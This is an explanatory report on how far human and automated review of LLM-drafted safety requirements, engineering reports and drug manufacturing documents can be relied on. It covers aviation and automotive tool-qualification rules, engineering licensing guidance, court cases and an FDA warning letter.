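People can be satisfied with AI drafts without being good at judging them. According to epocrates, 75 percent of the physicians in the patient-message experiment considered the drafts safe, and 80 percent agreed that the drafts reduced mental workload. Yet most of the physicians missed each error. The programmers who missed silent defects were also often highly confident. User surveys are therefore a poor way to tell whether review is working.

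People can match their trust in AI to its accuracy to some extent when they examine each output. The teaching experts in Dong and colleagues' experiment generally agreed less with the planted errors than with sound scores. They had made their own judgement first and had instructions to verify the AI's scores rather than copy them. In the experiment with 2,784 people, however, those with a more favourable general view of AI corrected fewer of its errors.

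People's ratings of a document are also linked to who they believe wrote it. In *Analysis of LLMs vs Human Experts in Requirements Engineering*, Hymel and Johnson (2025) asked 50 people with an idea for software to compare two requirements documents, one by GPT-4 and one by a freelance expert who had an hour to write it. They rated GPT-4's version 1.1 points higher on average, on a ten-point scale for how well the document matched their idea. But documents they believed a person had written averaged 8.52, compared with 7.38 for those they attributed to AI.

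This may reflect prejudice against AI, or participants may have assumed that the better document came from a person, since the questionnaire asked for ratings before it asked about authorship. Only 41.9 percent correctly identified the human-written document. In either case, an engineer's sense that a text "reads like an expert wrote it" is weak evidence that the text is correct.

There is little direct evidence on whether a review requirement makes people trust AI output more. The Volvo Penta staff were willing to use their compliance tool with human oversight, so a review rule may help a firm get such a tool adopted. The rule could also create misplaced trust if colleagues treat "reviewed" as "correct" and stop checking. A firm can reduce that risk by publishing its reviewers' measured detection rate next to the approvals, so that the next engineer knows what share of errors reviewers tend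 to miss.

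## Checked output or qualified tool in aircraft, cars and railways

Safety standards for aircraft, cars and railway signalling already contain a review threshold for the output of software tools. A company must either check the tool's output or qualify the tool, which means collecting formal evidence that people can rely on it without checking each output. The rule is older than LLMs but covers software tools in general, so it also applies when a company uses an LLM to draft safety requirements.

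### The rule for airborne software

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, covers tool qualification in section 12.2. A companion standard, DO-330, lists the objectives a qualified tool must meet. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, gives the method official standing in its 2017 circular, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*. The European counterpart is EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

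*Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an information paper by the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of the two bodies that publish the standards, states the rule most clearly. A tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output. If someone verifies the output independently of the tool, the tool needs no qualification, even if it could put errors into the software. The rule covers requirements, among other outputs. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) likewise states that an organisation that wants to skip full manual verification must qualify the tool.

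A tool's output can be verified without an expert reading it. Aerospace projects typically leave their compiler unqualified, because tests of the finished software verify the compiler's output. But the check has to be independent of the tool, so an LLM's own confidence score would not count.

When a tool does need qualification, the effort depends on what an error in the tool could do and on how critical the software is. Level A is the most critical. The tool qualification level (TQL) runs from 1, the strictest, to 5:

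| Possible effect of a tool error | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts an error into the software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Misses an error, and the company also drops another check because of the tool | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Misses an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A tool that checks work is much easier to qualify than one that produces it, because TQL-5 has 14 objectives and TQL-1 has 76. At TQL-5, the company doesn't have to show how the developer built the tool.

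According to *DO-330/ED-215* (Pothon, 2013), the committee behind DO-330 wanted assurance that tools are at least as dependable as the manual processes they replace. EPRI also proposed human performance, rather than perfection, as the benchmark for condition reports. But the aviation rule has no category for output that skips review because its confidence score is high. If Utility G had been writing aircraft software, it would have had to qualify its classifier, because the reports that bypassed its committee would have counted as unverified output.

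### Tool impact and error detection in cars

The automotive standard ISO 26262 produces a similar result by a different method. Part 8 sets two criteria for assessing each tool. *ISO 26262 Essentials*, a guide from the chipmaker Analog Devices, defines them, and *Tool Qualification*, a glossary from the software vendor itemis, explains how they combine.

Tool impact is TI1 if the company can argue that a malfunction could not affect safety, and TI2 in all other cases. Tool error detection depends on how confident the company is that it will prevent or detect a wrong output. It is TD1 for high confidence, TD2 for medium and TD3 for anything less. Together they give the tool confidence level (TCL):

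| Tool impact | Error detection | Tool confidence level |
|---|---|---|
| TI1 | Any | TCL1: no qualification |
| TI2 | TD1 | TCL1: no qualification |
| TI2 | TD2 | TCL2: qualification |
| TI2 | TD3 | TCL3: qualification with the most rigour |

The name is misleading, since a higher level means that the tool needs more evidence, not that it deserves more confidence.

Aviation's rule treats output as either verified or not, whereas ISO 26262 grades a check by how likely it is to catch errors. Grading is better because a review that misses half the errors provides little assurance. However, the definitions say "high" and "medium" without giving percentages, so each company has to decide what detection rate counts as high.

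A tool confidence level (TCL) applies to one use of a tool, not to the tool itself. In the *Tool Verification Report Template* from Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source car software project, engineers list every use case and assess the impact and detection for each. The same LLM could therefore be at TCL1 when it drafts text that engineers check and at TCL3 when its text goes straight into a design. *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) states that qualification applies only to a specific application and that the tool's user is fully responsible for it. A vendor can supply test reports and manuals, but a carmaker that buys a "qualified" tool still has to show that this evidence fits its own use.

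### An LLM that drafts safety requirements

Suppose a carmaker is developing power steering in which an electric motor helps turn the wheels. Under ISO 26262, its engineers begin with a hazard analysis, rating each hazardous event by its severity, how often drivers are exposed to it and how easily they could control it. LLMs are already being tried on this work. The benchmark *SAFARI* (2026) tests them on real industrial hazard analyses, including the safety goals that follow from the ratings.

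According to the team's analysis, the system has 50 milliseconds to react if the motor turns the wheels without a command. After that, the driver may lose control. An LLM reads the analysis and drafts 200 safety requirements. One requires the controller to cut power to the motor within 500 milliseconds instead of 50. The LLM also leaves out any requirement for handling a failed torque sensor, although the analysis lists that hazard.

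The tool's impact is TI2, because an error in a safety requirement could end up in the car. The rest depends on the review:

| | Experts review every requirement | No expert review |
|---|---|---|
| Error detection | TD1, if the review is good enough | TD3 |
| Result for a car | TCL1, no qualification | TCL3, qualification with the most rigour |
| Result for level A aircraft software | No qualification | TQL-1, 76 objectives |

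Later tests probably wouldn't catch the wrong figure or justify a better rating without expert review. A test engineer writes the test from the requirement, so a controller that reacts in 400 milliseconds passes. Tests can verify a compiler's output because engineers have requirements to test it against, but here the requirement itself is wrong.

The condition "if the review is good enough" is the weak point in the first column. Reviewers in the experiments on AI-written text caught between about 25 and nearly 90 percent of errors, and only the top of that range seems to qualify as high confidence. If ten of the 200 requirements are wrong and the experts catch six, the other four go into the design of a steering system, while the paperwork classifies the LLM as TCL1.

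An expert who reviews the drafted requirements one by one will not find a requirement that is missing. The expert also has to start from the hazards and check that a requirement covers each one. A company that wants to claim TD1 for an LLM should therefore do both reviews and measure how many planted errors each one catches, including deleted requirements.

### Why an LLM is hard to qualify

If the carmaker wanted to drop the expert review, it would have to qualify the LLM. Three properties of LLMs make that difficult.

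The most familiar problem is that an LLM can give different answers to the same question. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) explains that differences in hardware and software can still change the output even when the model is set to always choose the most probable next token. The paper offers a technical fix, and variation is probably the easiest of the three problems to solve. Solving it would not achieve much, though, because repeatability is not validation, as Tan (2026) points out in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*. An LLM could repeat the wrong valve rating as consistently as the right one.

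Updates are a bigger obstacle. For tools that companies qualified under the previous aviation standard, the FAA calls for a change impact analysis whenever the tool or its operating environment changes. Updates are a problem even for conventional software. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of an actively developed program that searches for faults in code, warns that each release that changes the program's capabilities may require requalification. Commercial LLMs also change through regular updates, according to *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025). A company can avoid these changes by running a frozen model on its own computers, but it then has to forgo improvements or repeat the work for each new version.

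The hardest problem is that an LLM accepts almost any input. At the stricter qualification levels, the tool's requirements must describe all of its functions. According to Pothon, they should also identify the ways it can fail and define how it responds to prevent wrong outputs. Nobody can write such requirements for a system that accepts any hazard analysis in any wording. Testing also helps less than with ordinary software. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) qualified a verification tool with a set of test cases and argued that a subset of the possible cases is sufficient. This is reasonable for a program that applies one fixed procedure to every input, but an LLM that handles one phrasing of a hazard correctly may still fail on another.

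ISO 26262 offers four methods of qualification, and each runs into at least one of these problems:

- Confidence from use requires a documented operating history, which an update makes partly obsolete.
- Evaluation of the development process requires the LLM provider to open its process to the carmaker.
- Validation by testing requires test cases that represent the real inputs, and thousands of them for a strict error limit.
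- Development according to a safety standard would have to happen before the carmaker ever sees the model.

Validating the tool seems most realistic for a narrow task, such as reading one field from one supplier's form. When the tool drafts safety requirements, engineers have to rely on checking its output.

In *Culture Clashes*, a paper for the automotive engineering society SAE, Thomas and Wagner (2026) look at LLM uses across the whole lifecycle of safety-critical systems. They classify each use by the LLM's autonomy, its impact and how observable its output is, and compare the safeguards with those for traditional engineering automation. Impact and observability resemble the two ratings in ISO 26262. Autonomy matters more for LLMs than for a compiler, because an LLM that carries out several steps may leave nothing for an expert to check between them. Thomas and Wagner conclude that LLMs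 can bring substantial benefits as support tools but are a significant source of development risk without safeguards.

They warn against rejecting LLMs without good reason as well as relying on them too much. Engineers who misread the tool rules can easily make the first mistake. The Forum for Aeronautical Software wrote its paper because drone developers had complained that qualification limited the tools they could use. Qualification need not limit most uses of an LLM, because a company that verifies the output does not have to qualify the tool.

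### Replacing the expert with a formal check

Pothon writes in *Dissimilar tools* that the verification can combine human reviews with automated checks by other tools. Software can therefore do part of the expert's work. If nobody verifies the checking software's results, that software needs to be qualified, but at TQL-4 or TQL-5 rather than TQL-1.

This makes it attractive to pair a tool that is too complex to qualify with a simple checker that a company can qualify. Wagner, Cofer and colleagues studied this idea in *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, a 2017 report for NASA. A complex program would verify aircraft software and produce a proof certificate, which a separate program would check. They investigated whether a company could qualify only the checker.

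The European Train Control System (ETCS) relies on track data such as speed limits, gradients and the positions of balises, the transponders between the rails that send messages to trains. Errors in this data can be dangerous. In 2019, a French high-speed train under ETCS control went through a set of points at 165 km/h where the limit was 100 km/h. The investigators recommended that evaluations of ETCS data use verification, testing and formal-proof tools. EN 50716, the current European standard for railway software, highly recommends formal methods at every safety level.

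*Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes how the authors' company, CLEARSY, combines Claude with a solver. The solver, a program that checks whether data satisfies a mathematical rule, is already certified as a verification tool for software up to the highest safety level. One rule requires two balises of the same group on the same stretch of track to be at least five metres apart. The solver checks every such pair and gives a counterexample if a pair is too close.

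So far, Claude has drafted the rules and the programs that read the track data, and engineers have reviewed its work. The next step, which is still a design, would let a signalling engineer ask for a change in ordinary language. Claude would propose an edit to the data, the solver would run the affected rules before it took effect, and the engineer would confirm the edit.

In a test on track data with planted faults, CLEARSY ran 42 rules in about five minutes. Seven rules found violations, each of which matched a planted fault, and 28 rules passed. The other seven, such as a rule about loops in a dataset without loops, had nothing to check. The solver reports these separately so that engineers don't mistake them for rules that passed.

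The method's main limit is the number of rules. Lecomte and Germain counted 147 rules in the European specifications:

| | Rules |
|---|---|
| Formalised so far | 22 |
| Checkable from the track data but not yet formalised | 21 |
| Need decoded messages, a simulated train or other information | 104 |

The solver does not flag an edit that breaks one of the 125 rules nobody has formalised. Other processes cover some of these rules. For example, a separate test campaign covers the encoding of messages. For the rest, the engineer's confirmation is the only check in this loop. CLEARSY has also written 60 rules for engineering practice and consistent data, but these don't fill the gaps in the specifications. An engineer who sees a list of passed rules may well assume that the whole edit is safe, so the screen should also show which rules the solver did not check.

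The solver also depends on correct rules. Some of Claude's drafts were plausible but wrong, including distance rules that did not precisely match the specification. Reviewers or the software caught the errors that Lecomte and Germain describe, but an undetected error in a rule would let bad data pass on every line. CLEARSY therefore has each rule reviewed by someone other than its designer, as it did before it used LLMs. It has not published how many of Claude's drafts its reviewers accepted, rejected or reworked.

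Claude wrote a scenario file for CLEARSY's train simulator that looked valid, but the simulator rejected it because it lacked two codes used to confirm a file's integrity. This is the best-documented rejection, but it is weak evidence for checking output as a method because it does not show that the check would catch a dangerous speed limit.

Even so, the solver spares experts from checking each new piece of track data against the specification. They review each rule once, and the solver applies it to every later line. This suits work with fixed rules and a growing amount of data, as with the valve standards that Gjerver and colleagues encoded.

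### What a formal check can miss

Tan separates two ways a formal check can fail. The checker may be unsound, meaning it passes something that breaks the rule. Or the rule may leave out part of what the engineers need, in which case even a perfect checker can pass something that doesn't meet their needs. Approving a rule records who approved it but doesn't prove that the rule is complete.

He applied this distinction to the structural analysis of a wing spar, the main beam inside a wing, and split the work into 17 units. For each unit he decided in advance whether to use AI and what criteria the result had to meet. An AI system wrote the program that generates the spar's geometry, and the program passed all 23 automatic checks on the first attempt. This shows that the arrangement works when the AI's output is good, but not how many faults the checks would catch, because the program wasn't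 faulty.

The calculated stresses were all within their limits, but some lacked enough evidence that they would stay the same with a finer calculation grid. Under Tan's rules, those results did not pass and went to an engineer for judgement. A firm could treat the valve the same way. The statement "215 psig is above 200" would pass only with the table row attached, and otherwise an expert would have to review it.

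Some outputs have no useful formal check. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) proposes choosing the control by how easy an output is to check and whether its effect can be undone. If checking is as hard as producing the output, the decision depends on human judgement. If the effect is also irreversible, the paper calls for human approval or no LLM in that step. Most supplier rejections would fall into this group.

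The same paper warns that a check loses its independence if the LLM writes or changes the criteria for judging its own work. CLEARSY's planned system comes close to this, since Claude drafted the rules and would later propose edits to be checked against those rules. The same misreading of the specification could end up in both the rules and the edits. The check's independence depends on the human review of the rules, so the unpublished results of that review are especially important.

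### An LLM as the checker

Where nobody can write formal rules, a company might have a second LLM check the first. Pan, Dadkhah and colleagues tested this on 50 Huawei manuals for configuring network switches (*Supporting System Testing with a Multi-Agent LLM-based Framework for Knowledge Graph Extraction*, 2026). One LLM agent extracted the configuration steps and the links between them. A second compared the result with the manual and scored it. If the score was too low, a third rewrote the first agent's instructions and the extraction ran again.

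The extractions scored high on correctness, averaging 0.97 to 0.99. Two of the researchers also judged the extractions from all 50 manuals. Their agreement with the LLM's judgements, measured by Cohen's kappa, was at least 0.72 on each of three tasks, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Most disagreements concerned categories or formatting and did not affect whether the extraction was useful.

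A company can't determine from a kappa of this size what share of errors the LLM catches. If 20 of 1,000 extractions are wrong, an LLM judge that flags 12 of them and nothing else has a kappa of about 0.75. A judge that flags all 20, along with 13 correct extractions, has about the same kappa. The first detects 60 percent of the errors and the second 100 percent, so the second is clearly better for a safety document. In a system like the one Pan and colleagues built, an error that the judge misses doesn't lower the score, so it never triggers a new extraction.

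Two LLMs may also make the same mistake. Tan cites a study of more than 350 language models that found their errors were substantially correlated. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different providers. A second model can still help, as the tests on invoices showed, but a company has to measure how much by testing the two models it plans to use on its own documents.

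Under the tool rules, an LLM judge whose approval replaces an expert's check is a tool with unverified output. It needs a lower qualification level than an LLM that writes requirements, because it can't put errors into the product directly. But, like that LLM, it produces varying output, changes over time and accepts open-ended text. Using the judge in addition to the expert's check is much easier to justify.

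NVIDIA takes this approach with the software requirements for its car operating system. In *Applying AI to safety-critical product development*, Di Miscio and Saracino (2026) describe an LLM tool that reviews human-written requirements but cannot edit them. They want AI to review documents before it is allowed to write any, because a tool that only reviews can miss errors but can't add them. The company has thousands of documents, and they estimate that comparing the tens of millions of possible pairs by hand would take tens of thousands of engineering days. They tune the tool to miss as little as possible and accept more false alarms.

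They expect the tool to be rated TI2 and TD1, and therefore TCL1, which requires no qualification, provided that nobody uses it as the only evidence that the requirements are adequate. The TD1 rating rests on the tool's design, on rules for how engineers use it and on later activities that would reveal an error. This argument is sound as long as the engineers review the requirements as carefully as they did before. If they start to read only what the tool flags, they will miss the errors it misses, and the high confidence behind TD1 will no longer be justified. NVIDIA could test for this by planting errors that the tool is known to miss.

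## What a licensed engineer must check before sealing a document

Under the tool standards for aircraft and cars, the value of a check depends on how likely it is to catch errors. Who controlled the work also matters under engineering licensing law. US states and Canadian provinces license professional engineers, who must sign off on certain documents, such as building plans, with a personal seal. An engineer who seals work without having controlled it risks disciplinary action.

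### Responsible charge

Engineers may seal a document only if they were in "responsible charge" of the work. A model law by NCEES, the national council of US licensing boards, defines this as "direct control and personal supervision" of engineering work, according to *Responsible Charge* by the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). Under NSPE's strict interpretation, the engineer must take part from conception to completion and either make the engineering decisions or supervise the people who make them. An engineer who only reviews finished drawings is not in responsible charge.

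States word the duty differently. California Business and Professions Code's *Section 6703* defines it as independent control of the work through "initiative, skill, and independent judgment", and the definition doesn't include financial liability. The Alabama Administrative Code adds legal responsibility for the work. Oregon Administrative Rules' *Responsible Charge* lists the acts that show it, including choosing the method, setting quality controls and correcting errors. In North Carolina, the engineer must also be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions, according to ethics slides from the state's transport department (NCDOT, 2026). This is a useful test for LLM output because an engineer who approved the valve rating of 170 psig without opening the table could not say which temperature it applies to.

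According to the US Construction Specifications Institute (CSI, 2024), laws typically require a seal only on certain documents but require a licensed professional to be in responsible charge of all engineering practice. For example, a letter rejecting a valve supplier may not need a seal, but an engineer may still have to be in charge of the technical judgement behind it.

Taking part "from conception to completion" is harder with an LLM than with a junior engineer. A junior engineer takes weeks over a design, and the supervisor sees the calculations along the way. An LLM can produce the whole draft in minutes, which leaves no work in progress to supervise. To stay in charge, the engineer has to divide the job into steps. For the valve, the engineer could first settle the design temperature and the standard, then check the rating, and only then ask the LLM whether the valve complies.

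### An ethics opinion on a report and a design

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review gives opinions on hypothetical cases. Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, concerns an experienced environmental engineer whose now-retired mentor used to review the engineer's drafts. A client asks for a report on a groundwater contaminant and for plans and specifications to change groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The engineer enters the client's information into AI software for both jobs.

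| | Report | Design documents |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's review | Checked key facts against journal articles, searched for copied phrasing, made small edits | Looked over the plans briefly and adjusted some elements to suit the site |
| What the client found | Some grammar to tidy, and a style that seemed to come from two authors | Misaligned dimensions and missing safety features that local regulations require |
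| Board's finding | Partly ethical | Unethical, because the engineer was not in responsible charge |

The board considered the engineer's review of the report sufficient. The engineer knew the subject and had checked the draft much as one would check an intern's, so the report remained under the engineer's direction and control. But the board objected that the engineer had uploaded the client's information without permission and had not cited technical sources. It treated the upload as equivalent to publishing the information, apparently because the software was open-source. That reasoning would apply to a public website, but an engineer can also run open-source software on a private computer.

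The board accepted the use of AI for the design too, but found the engineer's review too brief. It wrote that AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as human work. The engineer should have set guidelines and constraints for the solution, challenged the tool's proposals and understood the result before accepting it.

The two reviews differ most obviously in depth. The engineer compared the report with outside sources, but the opinion mentions no such comparison for the design. But depth doesn't fully explain the findings. Both times, the engineer gave the software the client's information and then reviewed what came back. Under NSPE's own definition, reviewing a document after someone else has prepared it is not enough, yet the board accepted that kind of review for the report.

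The difference makes more sense if the report mostly restated known facts, while the design consisted of decisions. An engineer can check a fact against a journal article after the AI has written it down, but a layout has no source to check against, so the engineer has to know what it must achieve before judging it. This resembles the distinction between extractions and recommendations, although the board does not draw it explicitly.

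As with the missing torque-sensor requirement, even an engineer who read the plans more carefully might not have noticed the missing safety features unless they had started from the local regulations.

The board also inferred from the errors that the review was insufficient. That inference is safe in a hypothetical case that describes the review as cursory, but a real disciplinary committee may know only that a sealed document contained an error. Careful reviewers also miss errors, and a careless review goes undetected when the draft is correct. An engineer therefore needs a record of which facts they checked and what they checked them against.

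The opinion is inconsistent on disclosure. In its discussion, the board writes that AI shaped both documents enough to warrant telling the client. It then concludes that the engineer had no obligation to do so unless the contract required it. NSPE's magazine version, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineer Practice* (2025), contains the same contradiction.

### What licensing bodies require

Licensing bodies in the US and Canada have published guidance on AI since late 2024. None of those compared here exempts any type of sealed document from review, but they differ on what the engineer must do and whether riskier work requires more review.

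| Place | What the engineer must do | What changes with risk |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | Control all AI-assisted work and be able to reproduce the output without AI | No separate rule |
| Alberta | Confirm AI results and validate every professional work product | No separate rule |
| Newfoundland and Labrador | Independently verify AI outputs | More oversight for LLMs and high-risk work |
| British Columbia and Ontario | Assess the risk and document the checks | A second professional reviews high-risk work |

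In its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), North Carolina's licensing board says that engineers must be able to reproduce the output without AI, though they need not do so each time. For the valve rating, the engineer must be able to read the table. The board also wants engineers to give an AI tool only data they have verified as accurate and complete. Taken literally, this would defeat the purpose of using AI to extract the rating, because verifying a 40-page data package takes far longer than looking up one rating in it.

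The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2024) explained that an earlier change to the state's rule on seals removed the word "employee". This makes the rule easier to apply to a draft written by AI.

APEGA, Alberta's engineering regulator, tells engineers to treat AI results like those from software, calculators or lookup tables, and to confirm that they are accurate and appropriate (*Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools*, 2025). The comparison could mislead, since engineers rarely recheck a calculator's arithmetic because the same inputs give the same answer every time, but an LLM that read one table correctly may misread the next.

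PEGNL's *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026), from the regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, says that engineers should test an AI tool on problems with known answers and find out where it fails. For most LLMs, PEGNL accepts that full verification of the tool may not be practical, and expects an independent review of the outputs instead. Aviation has the same choice between qualifying a tool and checking its output. But PEGNL lets engineers verify outputs by "traditional methods or professional judgment", and recalculating a load is a much stronger check than deciding that the figure looks reasonable.

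British Columbia's guidance comes closest to setting a review threshold. Under Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024), the engineer documents a risk assessment, and if the work is high-risk, a separate professional must review it. The engineer also needs to document AI-generated results and design decisions, but may not need to document help with grammar if an engineer reviews the text. Professional Engineers Ontario posted the British Columbia advisory as its own guideline in November 2025 (*EGBC Practice Advisory*, 2025).

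The British Columbia advisory also warns engineers not to rely on AI in projects with safety or environmental risks unless they understand the processes and reasoning behind the output. A workable reading is that engineers must be able to justify the result on engineering grounds, since requiring them to understand the LLM's internal workings would rule LLMs out of such projects.

These differences affect whether a firm can use a confidence threshold. Suppose an LLM extracts values for a report that will be sealed, and an engineer checks only the values with low confidence scores. In Newfoundland and Labrador, the high-scoring values would be unverified AI outputs, which the guideline does not allow. In British Columbia, the firm might have more room. The advisory says an engineer sometimes can't fully verify outputs before a decision, as when AI scores a large data set, and treats this as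 a risk to assess and reduce. A sampling audit could be part of that, but the engineer would still be responsible for every value.

Broader professional bodies give less detail. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) leaves responsibility for the final decision with the engineer and holds AI-assisted work to the same safety standards as other work. Engineering New Zealand's *AI in professional practice* describes AI as an assistant, not a decision-maker. NCEES wants independent checks before anyone implements an AI output. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors included the NCEES statement in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), with a letter explaining that Idaho has not adopted the statement into law.

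None of these bodies gives a detection rate or a minimum time for review, so "verify" can mean anything from a full recalculation to a quick read.

### Court cases and discipline

There seems to be no published disciplinary decision against an engineer over an AI-written report, so nobody yet knows how strictly the licensing bodies will apply their guidance. APEGA plans to treat complaints about AI like any other complaint. PEGNL's complaints committee will consider what the engineer did to verify the output, and engineers can't use faulty software as a defence.

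The closest court case concerns a 2020 explosion at a Houston factory that killed three people. 3M, which was responsible for maintaining the site's gas detection system, hired an expert from an engineering firm to report on the accident. He used ChatGPT to write significant portions of the report, according to 404 Media's *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*. Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026) says the other side's lawyers obtained 350 pages of his ChatGPT conversations. In one prompt he asked for a report showing that 3M was "0% at fault". In another he uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked what he was looking at.

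3M tried to disqualify its own expert, and the plaintiffs then called him to testify about his use of AI. The jury found 3M 30 percent responsible and awarded $61.5 million to 24 survivors, according to Arnold & Itkin's *Harris County Jury Awards $61.5 Million to Survivors of Watson Grinding Explosion* (2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' law firm. 3M plans to appeal. It is unclear how much the AI-written report influenced the verdict, or whether the expert was a licensed engineer or sealed the report. Even so, an engineer who asks an AI for a conclusion and then for arguments to support it is not exercising independent judgement.

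In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools*, a product-design case about a maul (a heavy splitting axe), the expert finished his report before asking ChatGPT how best to attach the head, and the answer supported his opinion. Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Expert’s Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* explains that the court allowed his testimony because he had not relied on ChatGPT to form that opinion. He had no engineering degree, so the case offers little guidance on licensed practice, but the court did give weight to the order in which he worked.

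Outside engineering, a federal court in Tacoma excluded an expert whose report contained invented citations to academic articles, according to NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI 'Hallucinated' Citations* (2026). An opponent can easily find invented citations, but a sealed design may have no opponent checking it for a wrong pressure rating.

### Sealing a document too long to check

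A seal covers the whole document, including the parts the engineer didn't check. Suppose an LLM drafts a 400-page design report containing 2,000 figures from other documents, 20 of which are wrong. Checking a figure takes a minute, so checking them all would take 33 hours, but the engineer has only eight, enough for 480 figures. If the engineer picks them at random and makes no mistakes, the check will find about five errors. About 15 will stay in the report, and the engineer who seals it is responsible for them.

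Liability may not be enough to make an engineer refuse to seal a report, although it is the reason usually given for refusing. Suppose each of the 15 remaining errors has a one in 1,000 chance of leading to a claim that costs the engineer $500,000. The expected loss is then $7,500. Checking the remaining 1,520 figures would take about 25 hours, or $3,800 at $150 an hour, so the engineer has good reason to insist on more time. But if the client won't wait and refusing means losing a $20,000 fee, an engineer who considers only the money will seal the report. If an employer or insurer would pay 90 percent of any claim, the engineer's expected loss falls to $750, and even the extra checking would cost more than it saves.

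An employer can pay damages for an engineer's mistake, but the engineer bears any penalty against their licence. According to the NCDOT slides, North Carolina's board can restrict an engineer's area of practice or require further education or re-examination. This supports California's definition, which requires the engineer to control the work regardless of who would pay for a mistake. The threat of such penalties is weak if boards rarely act, though, and the lack of published AI cases gives engineers little reason to expect that they will.

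Personal exposure also did not prevent the problem in the 3M case. The expert's report was 30 pages long, and he earned $90,000 at $475 an hour, or about 190 hours of work. He had time to check the report, and he knew that opposing lawyers would question him. One case can't show how engineers usually respond to liability, especially since a party to a lawsuit hires its expert to help its side, but it is a reason to doubt that responsibility alone makes people check carefully. Even an engineer who wants to check properly is subject to automation bias.

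An engineer who seals a report that is too long to check breaks the rule on responsible charge, which requires the engineer to refuse whether or not refusing is in their interest. In practice, refusing is easier with evidence that the draft is unreliable, and the eight hours are enough to find some. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 figures affect safety. The engineer could check all 200 in three hours and 20 minutes, then use the remaining time to check a random sample of 280 of the other 1,800. If 18 of those 1,800 are wrong, the sample has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one. If it does, the engineer can show the client the wrong figure and ask for the other 25 hours or a shorter report.

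## Two regulators' rules for AI-written drug manufacturing documents

Under engineering licensing law, the person who seals a document is responsible for it. Drug manufacturers give a similar role to their quality unit, a department that approves procedures, ingredients and finished batches. The unit enforces good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for making medicines. GMP controls documents as closely as equipment because staff make each batch by following a written record, so an error in the record's template is repeated in every batch.

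The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied an existing rule to a small firm that had let AI write its drug manufacturing documents. European regulators drafted a new rule that would keep LLMs out of the most important uses.

### The Purolea warning letter

Purolea Cosmetics Lab, in Livonia, Michigan, made homeopathic drugs, including products labelled for shingles and genital herpes. FDA inspected it in October 2025 and sent it a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), on 2 April 2026. The firm had told investigators it used AI agents to create its drug specifications, procedures and master production records. A specification lists the tests a drug must pass. A master production record is the template for every batch and lists the quantities, steps and checks. The public version of the letter does not identify the agents or quote the firm's prompts.

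FDA wrote that a firm using AI to help create documents must review them to make sure they are accurate and comply with GMP, and that Purolea had violated 21 CFR 211.22(c) by failing to do so. It did not object to the use of AI itself. That regulation makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting all procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity, regardless of who or what wrote them. Kalie Richardson, a lawyer interviewed by Eglovitch (2026) in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, read the letter the same way. In her view, the problem was that nobody had reviewed the documents and nobody at the firm knew enough about GMP to see that they were wrong.

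Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time FDA wrote to it. If it resumes production and uses AI for GMP work, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations" from the AI.

This is a review threshold of 100 percent for extractions and recommendations alike, with no exception for outputs with high confidence scores. The letter is addressed only to Purolea, but the rules it cites apply to every company that makes drugs for the US market, so other manufacturers should expect the same treatment for procedures and specifications. It is less clear whether FDA would expect a quality unit to clear minor outputs too, such as an LLM's summary of a meeting.

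Most of the letter covers problems unrelated to AI. Investigators found insects, filth, leaves and clutter in the building, and a loading door that opened the production area to the outdoors. The firm released products without testing them for harmful microbes. It did not adequately test its ingredients, some of which were at risk of a type of contamination that has killed people. It also relied on suppliers' certificates without checking that the suppliers' tests were reliable. Its quality unit did not ensure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. Two products lacked the approval that new drugs need.

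The AI-written specifications might still explain some of the missing tests, since a laboratory has no reason to run a test that the specification leaves out. But FDA does not make this connection, and a firm that tolerates insects in its factory might well have skipped the tests anyway. The letter also gives no count of the errors in the AI-written documents, so it is poor evidence of how well LLMs write them.

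### Finding what the AI left out

Process validation is evidence that a manufacturing process reliably makes a product that meets its specification. For a cream, a company might make several full-size batches, sample different parts of the mixing tank and show that the active ingredient is evenly spread. Purolea had distributed its drugs without process validation. When the investigators pointed this out, the firm replied that it had not known about the requirement because its AI agent's output had never included it.

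A reviewer could have confirmed every sentence in the AI's procedures and approved them all without noticing that a whole study was missing. The study would have had its own plan and report, and a master production record can be complete without mentioning it.

The draft in the steering example also left out the torque-sensor requirement, but the reviewer had a hazard analysis to compare with the draft. Purolea seems to have relied on the AI both to write the documents and to identify which documents and studies it needed.

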